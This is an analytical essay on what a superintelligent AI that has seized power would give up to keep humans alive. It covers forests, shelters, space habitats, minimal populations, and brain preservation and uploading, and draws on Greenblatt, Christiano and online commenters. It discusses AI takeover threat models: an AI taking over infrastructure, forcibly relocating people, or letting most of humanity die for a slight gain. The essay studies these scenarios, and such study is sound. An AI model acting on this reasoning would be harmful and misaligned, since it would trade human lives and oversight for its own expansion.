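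Soares expects an indifferent AI to harvest the biosphere for energy, but Christiano considers that energy negligible. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, mostly in plants, and burning all of it would release about 2 × 10²² joules. The Sun delivers that much energy to the Earth in a day and a half, and its total output reaches that amount in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

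Christiano is right about an AI with a large part of the Sun's output at its disposal. The comparison is less reassuring for an AI that has only just taken power, because the same fuel would run the present world economy for more than thirty years. An AI short of energy might therefore burn forests at first, although solar panels that generate the energy used to make them within days would soon be a better source. Even a small gain protects the forests only if the AI has some reason not to take it.

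A motive to protect living things might extend beyond people. The commenter who brought up extinct species was objecting to treating humans as special, and an AI that cared about all animals would have far more individuals to look after. On an intact Earth, though, protecting them too would take few extra resources. The sunlight and stable climate that keep people alive also keep wild animals alive, and millions of species can share one planet. The objection would be stronger if the AI had to house every species separately.

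An AI that cared about the welfare of individual animals, and not just the survival of their species, might not leave the Earth as it is. It could end livestock farming, or protect wild animals from hunger, disease and predators. That would take more supervision, and people might not recognize the planet they had asked to keep.

### A working civilization

The AI could leave every forest standing and still destroy civilization. Cities depend on power grids, fertilizer plants, ports, payment systems and thousands of specialized factories. An AI in a hurry would have reason to take over many of these, since using them is the fastest way to start expanding.

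Civilization's energy use is a small part of what a superintelligence would give up to keep it going. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 0.8 trillion watts. Their civilization uses about 25 times as much, and the Earth receives more than 8,000 times that amount in sunlight. If the AI is already sparing that sunlight, letting people use as much energy as they do today would add almost nothing to what it gives up.

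Letting people keep consuming as much as they do now would noticeably slow a superintelligence at the beginning, when the human economy was the only one it had. People and their governments consume roughly three-quarters of what the world produces. If the AI took over the whole economy but left that consumption alone, it could invest only the remaining quarter, and would stay two doublings behind an AI that took everything. That delay would be about two and a half years with production methods like today's, or two months if the economy doubled every month. The AI could shorten the delay by building its own factories beside the human ones, as long as it didn't take the copper and chips that people needed.

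Self-government takes hardly any resources, but it may be harder to preserve. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay doubts that property rights would be enough. A dog that owned property couldn't tell whether people were cheating it, and people dealing with a superintelligence might likewise soon sign away everything they had. A guaranteed income would keep them from destitution, but the AI would then have to decide what they couldn't spend it on, such as terrorism or, presumably, a rival AI. Another commenter thinks people would be pets at best, with great freedom in their private lives but no influence over the direction of civilization. Someone else added that pets have no say over the course of their own lives either.

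Even if the AI left the Earth to people, either it or they would have to limit the growth of energy use there. Balbi and Lingam find that if a civilization's energy use grows by about 1% a year, the resulting heat may make its planet uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years. People could stop increasing their energy use, or they could move their industry into space if the AI left them room there.

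## Life-support shelters and space habitats

An AI unwilling to limit its industry to protect the climate could still keep people's bodies alive in shelters on the damaged Earth or in space habitats. It would have to use machines to supply the air, water, food and bearable temperatures that the Earth now provides naturally.

### What a body needs

Space agencies know these needs in detail, because astronauts have to bring or recycle everything they use. NASA (2018) gives designers of life-support systems baseline values for a standard crew member, who weighs 82 kilograms and exercises every day.

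| Per day | One astronaut | Eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen breathed in | 0.82 kg | 6.5 million tonnes |
| Carbon dioxide breathed out | 1.04 kg | 8.3 million tonnes |
| Water for drinking and preparing food | 2.5 kg | 20 million tonnes |
| Food | 1.5 kg | 12 million tonnes |
| Energy in the food | 12.6 million joules | 1.2 trillion watts on average |
| Body heat to remove | 12 million joules | 1.1 trillion watts on average |

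The water figure is close to a bare minimum. NASA's later planning figures (2023) are 1.78 to 3.89 kilograms of drinking water a day, depending on the case, plus 0.4 kilograms for hygiene. The food figure is generous for humanity as a whole, which includes children and many small adults. Scott, Green and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Body size and its implications upon resource utilization during human space exploration* that a man 1.5 metres tall who did no exercise in space would use 8.9 million joules a day, while a man 1.9 metres tall who exercised as International Space Station crews do would use 17 million.

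Even at NASA's rate, the energy in everyone's food is only 1 part in 150,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth, and 1 part in 330 trillion of the Sun's output. Oxygen is even less of a problem on Earth, because the atmosphere holds enough for eight billion people to breathe for about 500,000 years without plants replacing any of it. In a sealed room, though, carbon dioxide becomes dangerous long before the oxygen runs out.

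NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) gives an operating range of 18 to 27 °C for crew cabins, so a shelter also has to remove the heat from bodies and machines, however hot it is outside.

### How far closed systems have come

*BIOS-3* (Salisbury, 1997) describes the Earth as closed to matter but open to energy. Sunlight comes in and heat goes out, while the same air, water and nutrients keep circulating. Engineers have tried to do the same on a small scale, mostly by growing plants that turn the crew's carbon dioxide back into oxygen and food.

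Soviet scientists at the Institute of Biophysics in Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, began their life-support experiments with algae grown in tanks under artificial light. According to the institute, one person needed eight square metres of algae to keep oxygen and carbon dioxide in balance. The institute ran ten experiments in BIOS-3, its sealed facility, with crews of one to three. The longest kept three men inside for 180 days in 1972 and 1973. Gitelzon, Degermendzhi and Tikhomirov report in *Closed Life Support Systems* that BIOS-3 could supply all of a small crew's air and water and more than half of its food. The crew also ate dried meat brought in from outside.

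Biosphere 2, a glass-roofed complex in the Arizona desert, was far larger and less predictable. Eight people sealed themselves inside in September 1991 and stayed for two years. They grew more than 80% of their food, but cloudy weather and insects hurt the harvests, and they had to eat less than usual. Microbes in the rich soil used oxygen faster than the plants could replace it. The concrete absorbed much of the microbes' carbon dioxide before the plants could turn it back into oxygen. After 16 months, the managers had to add oxygen from outside.

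The most thoroughly closed system so far is Lunar Palace 1 in Beijing. Beihang University reports that three people lived in it for 105 days in 2014 with 97% closure. In a later experiment, two groups of four took turns living there for a total of 370 days, and closure reached 98.2% (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The crews grew 35 kinds of plants, raised mealworms for protein, and recycled all their oxygen and water.

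Closure is the share of circulating material that a system recycles. Most of that material is water, which helps explain how the system could be 98.2% closed even though 27% of the food, by dry weight, came from outside. The 1.8% that was not recycled is roughly a third of a kilogram per person per day. For eight billion people, that would be about 3 million tonnes a day, which is less than the amount of iron ore the world already mines.

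The experiment also showed how quickly a small system can fail. During the last month, the researchers cut the power for two to four hours at a time, and carbon dioxide rose by 250 to 310 parts per million every hour. At that rate, it would have climbed from its average level to NASA's limit for the International Space Station in 13 to 16 hours. People in a shelter this small would depend on the AI every day.

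Lunar Palace 1 also gives some idea of how much power a shelter needs. Its crops took up 30 square metres per person, under lamps that gave them between an eighth and two-fifths of the usable light of full sunlight. With today's best LEDs, that would take about five kilowatts per person. Growing the rest of the food would raise this to seven, and machines to clean the air and water and remove heat would need more. So the round figure of ten kilowatts per person used earlier is realistic for a shelter that grows its food this way.

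Eight billion people would need 80 trillion watts, which is 1 part in 2,200 of the sunlight reaching the Earth, or 1 part in 5 trillion of the Sun's output. Growing edible microbes on hydrogen can turn electricity into food more efficiently than growing wheat under lamps, so an AI willing to feed people microbes could use less power.

None of this shows that a sealed system can support a city for centuries. The largest experiment had eight people in it, and it ran short of oxygen. But shelters on Earth would not have to be sealed nearly as well as a habitat in space, which has to recycle almost everything. As long as there was air and water outside, the AI could filter the air, distil the water and dig up whatever minerals the farms lacked.

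### Getting everyone inside

Greenblatt describes a sequence in which the AI expands first, then shelters people, and then continues expanding. In his notes for Redwood Research, he guesses that sheltering people would delay the AI by less than a month. Some rough figures show what would have to be true for that guess to be right.

Suppose each person gets 40 square metres, the floor area per person in Lunar Palace 1. An apartment building with that much floor weighs about 50 tonnes, so shelters for everyone would weigh about 400 billion tonnes. They would cover an area the size of Poland if they had one storey, or slightly more than Belgium if they had ten. The world produces about 30 billion tonnes of concrete a year, so producing the material alone would take 13 years at that rate.

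An AI could do it much faster once its industry had grown. If its output of building materials grew in proportion to its energy use, seven doublings would cut the 13 years to 38 days, and eight would cut them to 19. With solar power, it could not wait much longer than that, because after about eight doublings there would be no land left for people to live on in the meantime. With fusion power, it might reach twelve doublings, and the work would take little more than a day.

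Waste heat might not stop it from getting that far. The oceans heat up slowly, which delays the warming from a given amount of industry. If industry doubled every month, the total heat released by the twelfth doubling would warm the top 70 metres of the oceans by only about 3 °C. The land would heat up faster, especially near the factories, and pollution could make the air dangerous sooner. The AI could house the people in the worst-affected places first.

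Moving everyone into shelters in a month would mean admitting 3,100 people every second. With 100,000 shelters, each housing 80,000 people, about two people would enter each one every minute. Transport would not be a serious obstacle if the shelters were near where people lived. In China, which has a sixth of the world's population, officials counted about nine billion trips in the 40 days around the Lunar New Year in 2025, most of them by road.

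New farms would produce nothing for the first two or three months, but the world stores roughly 900 million tonnes of grain, enough to feed everyone for more than four months at NASA's rate. The AI would have to bring the grain inside before the barns and ports that held it were gone.

Getting people to cooperate could be harder. They would be taking orders from a machine that had just seized the world, and many would expect the shelters to be a trap. If 1% refused to go, the AI would have to find 80 million people, some of them armed, and move them by force, or leave them to die. Hospital patients would also need careful handling, and remote villages would take longer to evacuate. An AI with billions of robots could do all this without stopping the rest of its industry, but one with a very weak reason to save people might give up on anyone who was hard to move.

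Greenblatt's figure of one month is therefore reasonable if the AI's industry has grown at least a hundredfold by the time people have to move, and if the AI already knows how to build shelters that work. The second condition deserves more attention, because concrete factories are no help if a shelter is losing oxygen and nobody knows why. The AI would probably have to test its designs for months, but it could do this while its industry was growing. If it started testing only when the danger arrived, the delay would more likely be closer to a year.

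After the move, the shelters would have to withstand whatever the AI did to the surface. Heat takes about three centuries to spread through 100 metres of rock, so deep shelters would stay cool for a long time even under boiling oceans. But they would still have to pump their own heat out to somewhere hotter. Fourteen doublings of energy use would eventually bring the surface to 128 °C. At that temperature, even a perfect heat pump would need 37 watts to remove every 100 watts of heat from a room at 20 °C, which would raise the power needed by more than a third. No shelter on Earth would survive if the AI then took the planet apart.

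### Moving into space

Habitats in space avoid that problem. The best-known design, the Stanford torus, comes from *Space Settlements* (1977), the report of a 1975 summer study by NASA and Stanford University. It is a wheel 1.8 kilometres across, with a hollow rim 130 metres wide where 10,000 people live. The wheel turns once a minute, which presses residents against the outer side of the rim as firmly as gravity holds people to the ground on Earth.

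The torus weighs about 10 million tonnes, or 1,000 tonnes per resident. Nearly all of this is a shield of lunar material that protects people from cosmic rays. For each resident, the structure, soil, water and buildings add only a few tens of tonnes, and the air adds 4.4 tonnes. At this rate, eight billion people would need 800,000 toruses with a total mass of 8 trillion tonnes. That is about 1.2 times the mass of Eros, a near-Earth asteroid of 6.7 trillion tonnes. The habitats would use 1 part in 300,000 of the asteroid belt, or 1 part in 41 million of Mercury.

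The AI might have little other use for most of that, because almost any rock will work as a shield. An industry that takes planets apart for their metals would produce enormous amounts of slag, which it could pack around the habitats. Nitrogen for the air is scarcer on asteroids, but the Earth's atmosphere contains more than 100,000 times as much air as all the habitats would need.

Lifting people off the Earth takes surprisingly little energy in principle. Escaping the planet's gravity takes 62.5 million joules per kilogram. If each person and their luggage weighed 100 kilograms, the total would be:

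62.5 million J/kg × 100 kg × 8 billion people ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ J

Lifting all 8 billion people into space would take about as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight in five minutes, or as humanity uses in a month, not counting the rockets and fuel. Real rockets need much more, since they have to lift themselves and their fuel. A rocket like Starship burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane to reach orbit. If each flight carried 100 people, as SpaceX hopes Starship one day will, the AI would need 80 million flights, and their fuel would contain as much energy as humanity uses in six years. Burning it would add about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air, roughly six years of today's fossil fuel emissions, unless the AI made the methane from carbon dioxide already there.

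To finish in 80 days, the AI would need a million rockets each flying once a day, which is about twelve launches a second. Building them would take around 400 million tonnes of steel, a fifth of the world's annual production. An industry only a few times the size of today's could build them, although nobody has operated a launch system like this. An AI in less of a hurry could spread the flights over ten years, at 22,000 a day. It could also build something more efficient than rockets, such as a long electromagnetic track.

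If people were already in shelters, the AI would probably have no reason to hurry to move them into space. At the start of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for taking Mercury apart, machines could not realistically dig up enough rock for everyone's habitats, but in the final years they would do it in a few seconds. An AI that wanted people in space could therefore leave them underground for a generation and still lose almost no time by moving them, though many of the older people would die before the move.

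The torus has 68 square metres of ground per resident, with houses, parks and farms on several levels. A shelter could be equally roomy, but people in space could keep building more of these wheel-shaped habitats and form many separate societies, so that a plague or a broken air system in one would not kill everyone. If the AI left them their sunlight and some rock, their home could last as long as the Sun.

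Recycling would be a much smaller problem than in a small capsule. If a habitat lost material at the same rate as Lunar Palace 1, each resident would need about 13 tonnes of new supplies per century, just over 1% of their share of the torus's mass. A cargo of asteroid rock and ice could provide them.

If people were free to keep building habitats and their population grew by 1% a year, the habitats would use up the entire asteroid belt in less than 1,300 years. The AI would eventually have to limit either the number of people or the matter they could use. In a shelter, it would have to set a limit much sooner, because there would be no room for the second generation's children.

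### How few people would be enough

The estimates so far are for keeping everyone alive. An AI that wanted only to prevent human extinction could keep far fewer people. Researchers have tried to estimate how many people a lasting population needs, mostly for voyages to other stars.

The anthropologist John Moore estimated in 2002 that about 160 people could sustain themselves for 200 years, or about half as many if they started as young couples and had their children late. His main concern was that everyone could find a partner. In *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014), Cameron Smith, another anthropologist, calculated that travellers would need to number 14,000 to 44,000 to arrive in good genetic health after five generations, even if a disaster killed many of them on the way. He recommended 40,000.

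In 2018, Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a 6,300-year voyage and found that a crew of 98 could survive it under strict rules about who could have children, when and with whom. In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020), Jean-Marc Salotti calculated that a settlement on Mars would need at least 110 people, because a smaller group would not have enough hours in the day to make everything it needed.

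Genetics explains much of the difference between a hundred people and tens of thousands. If N people have children at random, the population loses about 1/(2N) of its genetic variety each generation. Over a thousand years, or 40 generations, 100 people would lose 18% of it and 10,000 people would lose 0.2%. A smaller group is also more likely to die out from an accident or an epidemic.

A superintelligence would remove most of these reasons for a larger group. It could do all the work, prevent most disasters, and keep frozen eggs and sperm from millions of people to restore any lost genetic variety. In the extreme case, it could keep nobody alive and grow new people from the frozen cells later.

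A smaller group would save the AI time, but most of the saving comes from the first large cut in the group's size. The table below uses the same 50 tonnes of building material per person.

| People in shelters | Building material | Time at today's output | Time after eight doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 400 billion tonnes | 13 years | 19 days |
| 80 million | 4 billion tonnes | 7 weeks | 5 hours |
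| 40,000 | 2 million tonnes | 35 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 100 | 5,000 tonnes | 5 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

If the AI stopped expanding for 19 days, it would lose about 1 part in 100 billion of its reachable resources. It would avoid nearly all of that loss by sheltering only one person in a hundred, or 80 million people. Reducing the number from 80 million to 100 would save only five more hours. The AI would also not need to pause for a small group, because it could build their shelter at the beginning, using today's factories, and let everyone else die later.

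This matters most for an AI at the lower end of the range that Christiano and Greenblatt discuss. An AI that would give up a billionth of its resources could easily save everyone. One that would give up only a trillionth could accept a delay of two days. At eight doublings, that would be enough to shelter about 800 million people, a tenth of those alive. It could save more if it used less than 50 tonnes per person, or if fusion power allowed it to wait for more doublings. Nobody knows the real figures well enough to place the cut-off there, but somewhere in this range the number of survivors begins to depend on how much the AI would give up.

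Assuming that AIs take over, Greenblatt estimates in his notes a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. That leaves a 10% chance that most people die but humanity survives.

### What the same matter could compute

One commenter on Greenblatt's notes argues that all these sums should compare people with what the AI could do with the same matter, not with its total wealth. The commenter supposes that a person weighs 80 kilograms and needs 100 times that weight to live in minimal comfort, or about eight tonnes. If the AI turned those eight tonnes into the best computer it could plausibly build, one second of that computer's work would equal three billion years of work by all of today's computers. The commenter therefore rejects the idea of an AI keeping people alive without uploading them.

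Eight tonnes for each of eight billion people is 64 billion tonnes, or 1 part in 5 billion of Mercury's mass. The AI would give up an enormous amount of computation because its computers would be so good, but they would be just as good everywhere else, so Mercury alone would still give it five billion times as much. Whether it would mind the loss depends on whether it cares about the share of computation it gives up or the absolute amount.

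For an AI that cares about the absolute amount, the commenter has greatly understated the loss. If sheltering everyone takes 19 days, each person delays the AI by about 0.2 milliseconds. By Ord's figures, between one and 120 stars go out of reach in those 0.2 milliseconds. A star contains far more matter than eight tonnes, and the AI could have turned all of it into computers too. An AI that preferred even one star's worth of computation to a human life would therefore not pause to shelter anybody, whatever the shelter weighed.

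Another commenter accepts the argument and suggests that, if matter is so much more useful as computers, people who thought carefully about their own values might also prefer a universe without biological humans. The commenter finds this idea heretical but isn't sure it's wrong.

Greenblatt replies that people who already exist have a claim that merely possible minds don't have. He doubts that humans who controlled the future would kill aliens who wanted to keep living on their planet instead of making way for computers, or do anything as bad to them. He finds it reasonably plausible that an AI would have the same respect for the wishes of minds that already exist.

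This answers the objection only for an AI that has such respect. As Greenblatt acknowledges, an AI that cares only about how the universe's matter ends up has no reason to favour the arrangement it started with. But the reply shows that valuing computation need not lead to killing people for it. Most people would not kill a stranger to free up a kilogram of silicon, however many useful calculations it could do.

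The first commenter doubts that people respect aliens' wishes as much as Greenblatt supposes. The commenter imagines a planet of conscious beings whose morality requires them to build a machine that will turn them all, including their children, into paperclips. These beings would not accept a large gift of paperclips instead. The commenter predicts that many humans would demand violent intervention, which would threaten the beings' existence as they understood it. But those humans would want to save the children, so their demand is weak evidence that humans would kill peaceful aliens for their planet's raw materials.

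Another comment describes a more likely compromise, in which people might care about the aliens' wishes but upload them anyway, because computers could support vastly more aliens and humans with the same resources.

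## Stored brain scans and later simulation

An AI that kept people as data would have to reach each brain while it was still intact, scan it and store the result, but it would not need to feed people or clean their air. It could run the scan immediately, a million years later, or never.

Nobody can map a living brain down to its synapses, the junctions where nerve cells pass signals to each other. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers fix the tissue with chemicals after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each cell from one slice to the next, and people correct the mistakes. Unless an AI invented a much better method, it could not scan people and also leave them living in their bodies.

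### How far brain mapping has come

Complete wiring diagrams of a nervous system, called connectomes, exist only for small animals. Researchers have about ten for the worm *C. elegans* and several for the fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. *Catena* (2026), which presents software for automating the mapping, notes that people spent nearly a decade mapping by hand a fruit fly larva with about 3,000 neurons. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, which are much larger than a fly's. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

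The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of a brain, taken from a patient during epilepsy surgery. Shapson-Coe and colleagues published it in 2024, and the images take up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Their software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, but experts needed more than three and a half hours to correct each neuron and had finished only 104 cells when the team released the data. At that pace, correcting one person's 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours.

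A superintelligence would not use people to map brains, and mapping is already getting cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost per neuron at about $16,500 for the first worm and roughly $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the traces of its neurons another $7–21 billion. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, newer AI tools have cut the cost of correction to about that of imaging.

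Today's best electron microscopes record about 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second in continuous use. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a human brain has about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels, so one microscope would need 190,000 years to image it.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now think such a simulation will eventually be achieved, probably in a few decades. A superintelligence might need much less time, though nobody has worked out how much less.

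### What the wiring leaves out

Wiring alone can predict a surprising amount of what a brain does. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues built a working model from the fruit fly's connectome, using very simple neurons and adjusting only one number, the overall strength of the synapses. The model correctly predicted 91% of the 164 experimental results they checked. But these results mostly concerned feeding and grooming, which are very different from a person's memories and character.

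Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that a scan also has to record molecules. Two synapses that look alike under an electron microscope can behave differently, because their behaviour depends on which receptors they have and how these are arranged. They want to train software to predict activity from structure, using tissue whose activity researchers measured before imaging it. There is not yet enough of this data. They suggest starting with the retina, and concede that if the method fails even there, the whole programme fails.

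An AI could save people before solving this problem. It could learn how synapses work from any human tissue and later apply the results to every stored brain scan, if the scans had recorded the right molecules. If they had recorded only shapes, the other details would be lost, because scanning destroys the brain. An AI that was unsure which details mattered would do better to keep the brain itself for now.

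Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether a faithful emulation needs the person's original body as well as their brain. Some think it does, because hormones affect mood and people's skills are tuned to their own limbs. Others reply that people can lose limbs and organs and keep their memories and personality. Scanning the whole body in the same detail would produce about sixty times as much data as scanning the brain alone, so an AI would have reason to use a generic simulated body if that worked.

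### Preserving brains before scanning them

Scanning everyone's brain within a year would take 1.5 quadrillion microscopes like today's. If each weighed a tonne, together they would weigh nearly 200 times as much as space habitats for the whole population. An AI would surely build better scanners, but it might not have them by the time its industry made the Earth dangerous.

A superintelligence could preserve the brains and scan them later, taking as long as it needed. Fixatives such as glutaraldehyde lock proteins in place and stop decay. In *Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation* (2015), Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described pumping fixative through the blood vessels of rabbit and pig brains, adding a kind of antifreeze, and storing them at −135 °C. The connections between neurons still looked well preserved under an electron microscope. The fixative kills every cell, though, so a brain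 stored this way is useful only if someone can eventually scan it and run a simulation from the scan.

The brains of everyone alive weigh about 11 million tonnes. Without containers, they would fit into a cube a little over 210 metres on each side. A store that large is easy to keep cold, since heat enters only through its surface, which is small relative to its volume. Some craters near the Moon's poles never receive sunlight and stay colder than −135 °C without refrigeration.

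Getting the brains into storage in good condition is the difficult part. If a machine needs three hours per person, the AI would need about 33 million machines to preserve everyone in a month. At 200 kilograms each, they would weigh about 7 million tonnes in total, well under 1% of the world's annual steel production. So an AI could preserve everyone with an economy no larger than today's, whereas sheltering everyone that quickly would first require about eight doublings of its industry.

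This assumes that people reach the machines alive, whereas the victims whose brains robots scan in *AI 2027* are already dead. Brain tissue begins to break down within hours of death, and faster in hot places. If everyone died on the same day, robots would have to reach more than 90,000 bodies a second to preserve them all within the next day. An AI that wanted good scans would do better to take people alive, but many would resist this even more than moving into a shelter.

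### The mass of the archive

A cubic millimetre scanned at 10-nanometre resolution contains 10¹⁵ voxels. At two bytes each, they would take up 2 petabytes, somewhat more than the human sample from 2024. A whole brain would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, where a zettabyte is a million petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of about 16 zettabytes for all the world's digital storage in 2025, enough for the raw scans of about seven people. At 25-nanometre resolution, each brain would take about a fifteenth as much.

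Existing compression software saves even more space, since it can shrink such images by a factor of 128 without making the neurons harder to trace. A scan of an average brain would then take up about 19 exabytes (thousandths of a zettabyte), or 1.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

How much the archive weighs depends on what the AI writes it on. In 2017, Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski showed that DNA could store computer files at a density of 215 petabytes per gram. At that density, the archive for everyone would weigh:

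(1.5 × 10²⁰ bits per brain × 8 billion brains) ÷ (1.7 × 10¹⁸ bits per gram) ≈ 7 × 10¹¹ grams

That is 700,000 tonnes, or about the weight of two Empire State Buildings. The table below covers other levels of detail and, for comparison, storage on 30-terabyte hard drives weighing 0.7 kilograms each.

| Record of each person | Data | On hard drives, per person | In DNA, per person | In DNA, everyone |
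|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare wiring, about ten bytes per synapse | 1 petabyte | 23 kg | 5 milligrams | 37 tonnes |
| One-colour scan, compressed | 19 exabytes | 440 tonnes | 87 grams | 700,000 tonnes |
| 30-colour scan, compressed | 560 exabytes | 13,000 tonnes | 2.6 kg | 21 million tonnes |
| One-colour scan, uncompressed | 2.4 zettabytes | 56,000 tonnes | 11 kg | 89 million tonnes |

The 30-colour scan is closest to what Kording and colleagues want, because each colour can mark a different kind of molecule. Even stored in DNA, the scan would weigh about twice as much as the brain it describes. This is another reason to keep the brain until the AI knows which details it can throw away.

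Stored on hard drives, even the compressed one-colour scan would weigh almost nine times as much as the building material for that person's shelter. An archive would be light only if the AI had much denser storage than people use today. DNA can hold data that densely, but writing it is still far too slow and expensive for archiving brain scans.

### The power to run everyone

An archive in DNA needs hardly any power until someone reads it. Running the minds would take more. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating one person would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on how much biological detail the simulation has to include. Zanichelli and colleagues think it is still an open question how much detail is needed.

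They do give figures for two fairly simple kinds of model. For a mouse, they estimate 300,000 to 4 million operations per second for each neuron. If human neurons needed the same, a human brain would need between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They also say that a moderately detailed model of a human brain would need a cluster close in capability to Colossus, which xAI built with 100,000 chips. In theory, Colossus could perform about 10²⁰ operations per second. Neither kind of model includes long-term learning, so a person running on one could not form new memories. A faithful emulation might well need more computing power than either.

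Simulations the size of a human brain already exist. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on most of a Chinese supercomputer, at a sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. The simulation doesn't reproduce any particular person's brain, because the researchers estimated the connections between regions from MRI scans, and the program can save memory by generating individual synapses from random numbers whenever it needs them. An emulation of a real person would have to store that person's own synapses and, unlike this simulation, let them change.

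The next table assumes that today's AI chips perform roughly 10¹² operations per joule, and its last column assumes chips a million times as efficient. Those chips would probably be near the limit for ordinary computers, which erase many bits per operation and, at room temperature, must release at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat for each bit erased.

| Operations per second, per person | One person, today's chips | Everyone, today's chips | One person, better chips |
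|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 kilowatt | 8 trillion watts | 0.001 watts |
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | 300 kilowatts | 2,400 trillion watts | 0.3 watts |
| 10²⁰ | 100 megawatts | 800,000 trillion watts | 100 watts |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁸ watts | 8 × 10²⁷ watts | 10¹² watts |

Uploads therefore do not necessarily use less energy than bodies. A person in a shelter needs about ten kilowatts. An upload that took 10²⁰ operations per second would need 10,000 times as much on today's chips, and running everyone this way would take more than four times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. On the better chips, the same upload would use 100 watts, as much as a resting human body. At the top of the 2008 range, running everyone on today's chips would take the output of 21 Suns. A real brain uses about 20 watts, so in that case an AI would use far less energy by keeping people in their bodies.

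The AI could also run everyone slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, a mind needs a thousandth of the power, and the simulated people would notice no difference unless they could see a clock outside. Lu and colleagues ran one human-scale simulation on about 14,000 graphics chips, and it was 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Updating synapses only when a signal arrives, instead of thousands of times a second, could reduce the computation about another hundredfold.

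One commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research guesses that a kilogram of matter could perform at least 10³⁵ operations per second. At that rate, eight milligrams could simulate all of humanity at 10²⁰ operations per second per person. But if each operation erased even one bit, a kilogram of this computer would give off nearly 300 trillion watts of heat at room temperature, about fifteen times as much power as humanity uses. Unless the AI could build computers that almost never erase bits, it would run short of energy and cooling long before it ran short of matter.

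### How much cheaper than living bodies?

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research estimate that uploads would take about a trillionth of reachable resources and an intact Earth less than a billionth. He has also guessed that keeping people physically alive would take between one and a thousand times the resources of uploading them. A commenter on his notes finds even a thousand implausibly low, and contrasts supporting people for generation after generation with storing data that the AI runs only if it finds a buyer.

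The commenter is right about materials and power. One person's share of a space habitat weighs about 1,000 tonnes, 11 million times as much as a compressed brain scan stored in DNA. The habitat also needs power for as long as anyone lives there, while the scan needs almost none.

Greenblatt replies that these losses hardly matter compared with the delay at the start. Habitats for everyone would take only one part in 250 trillion of the Sun's mass, and a patient AI would lose far less by giving up a whole star than by waiting a month. The AI has to hold back while it rounds people up and either builds shelters for them or scans them, and he expects the two delays to be similar. The commenter comes to agree that the initial delay is the main question, but still thinks that losing whole galaxies to it sounds like a very large sacrifice.

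If the initial delay matters most, how much the AI saves by uploading people instead of sheltering them depends on which job takes longest. Greenblatt's figures imply a modest saving, because a month's delay loses about fifteen trillionths of the resources the AI could eventually obtain. If rounding people up takes most of the time, uploading saves almost nothing, since the AI has to round them up either way. If the AI has to act while its industry is still about the size of today's, producing the material for shelters would take 13 years, over 150 times as long as a month spent preserving brains. If it insists on scanning everyone at once with something like today's microscopes, uploading takes far longer than building shelters.

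Uploading is the way to keep everyone that uses the fewest resources only if the AI has very fast scanners or preserves the brains first. If industry is doubling every month, giving up about 4.5% of its machines once would set the AI back two days, which is the delay that Greenblatt's trillionth allows. That share looks like more than enough for 33 million preservation machines, even quite early on, provided that collecting people doesn't delay the AI's other work.

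### Re-creating people from records

An AI could save even more time by preserving nobody and keeping only records. A person's genome takes up about 1.5 gigabytes, so the genomes of everyone alive would fill about 12 exabytes, less than one compressed brain scan. DNA survives in a corpse long after the brain has decayed, so the AI could collect it without hurrying. Most letters, photographs and videos are already on computers, so the AI would only have to avoid deleting them.

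Simulating people from these records later would take little of the energy available to an AI that controlled a star. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom estimated that simulating the minds of everyone who has ever lived would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. He assumed 100 billion people who lived for 50 years each, with brains that perform 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. (Those numbers multiply to about ten times his total, which makes little difference here.) He thought a planet-mass computer could perform 10⁴² operations per second, so it could run the whole simulation in a second with a millionth of its capacity. Today's chips would need about 10²⁴ joules for 10³⁶ operations, which the Sun gives off in less than three thousandths of a second. If each mind needed 10²⁰ operations per second, simulating everyone would take about 40 seconds of the Sun's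 output.

But Bostrom was estimating how much computation it would take to simulate people like those who have lived, not to recover particular people. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which reproduces what someone does, from an emulation, which reproduces the brain processes behind it. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably make up a memory. An emulation of the writer would either remember the event or know that it didn't.

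More computing power would not recover memories missing from the records. If the records determined everything about a person except the answers to 100 independent yes-or-no questions, they would still fit about 10³⁰ different people. An AI that simulated all of them could not tell which one had lived.

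## Whether a scanned or re-created person has been kept alive

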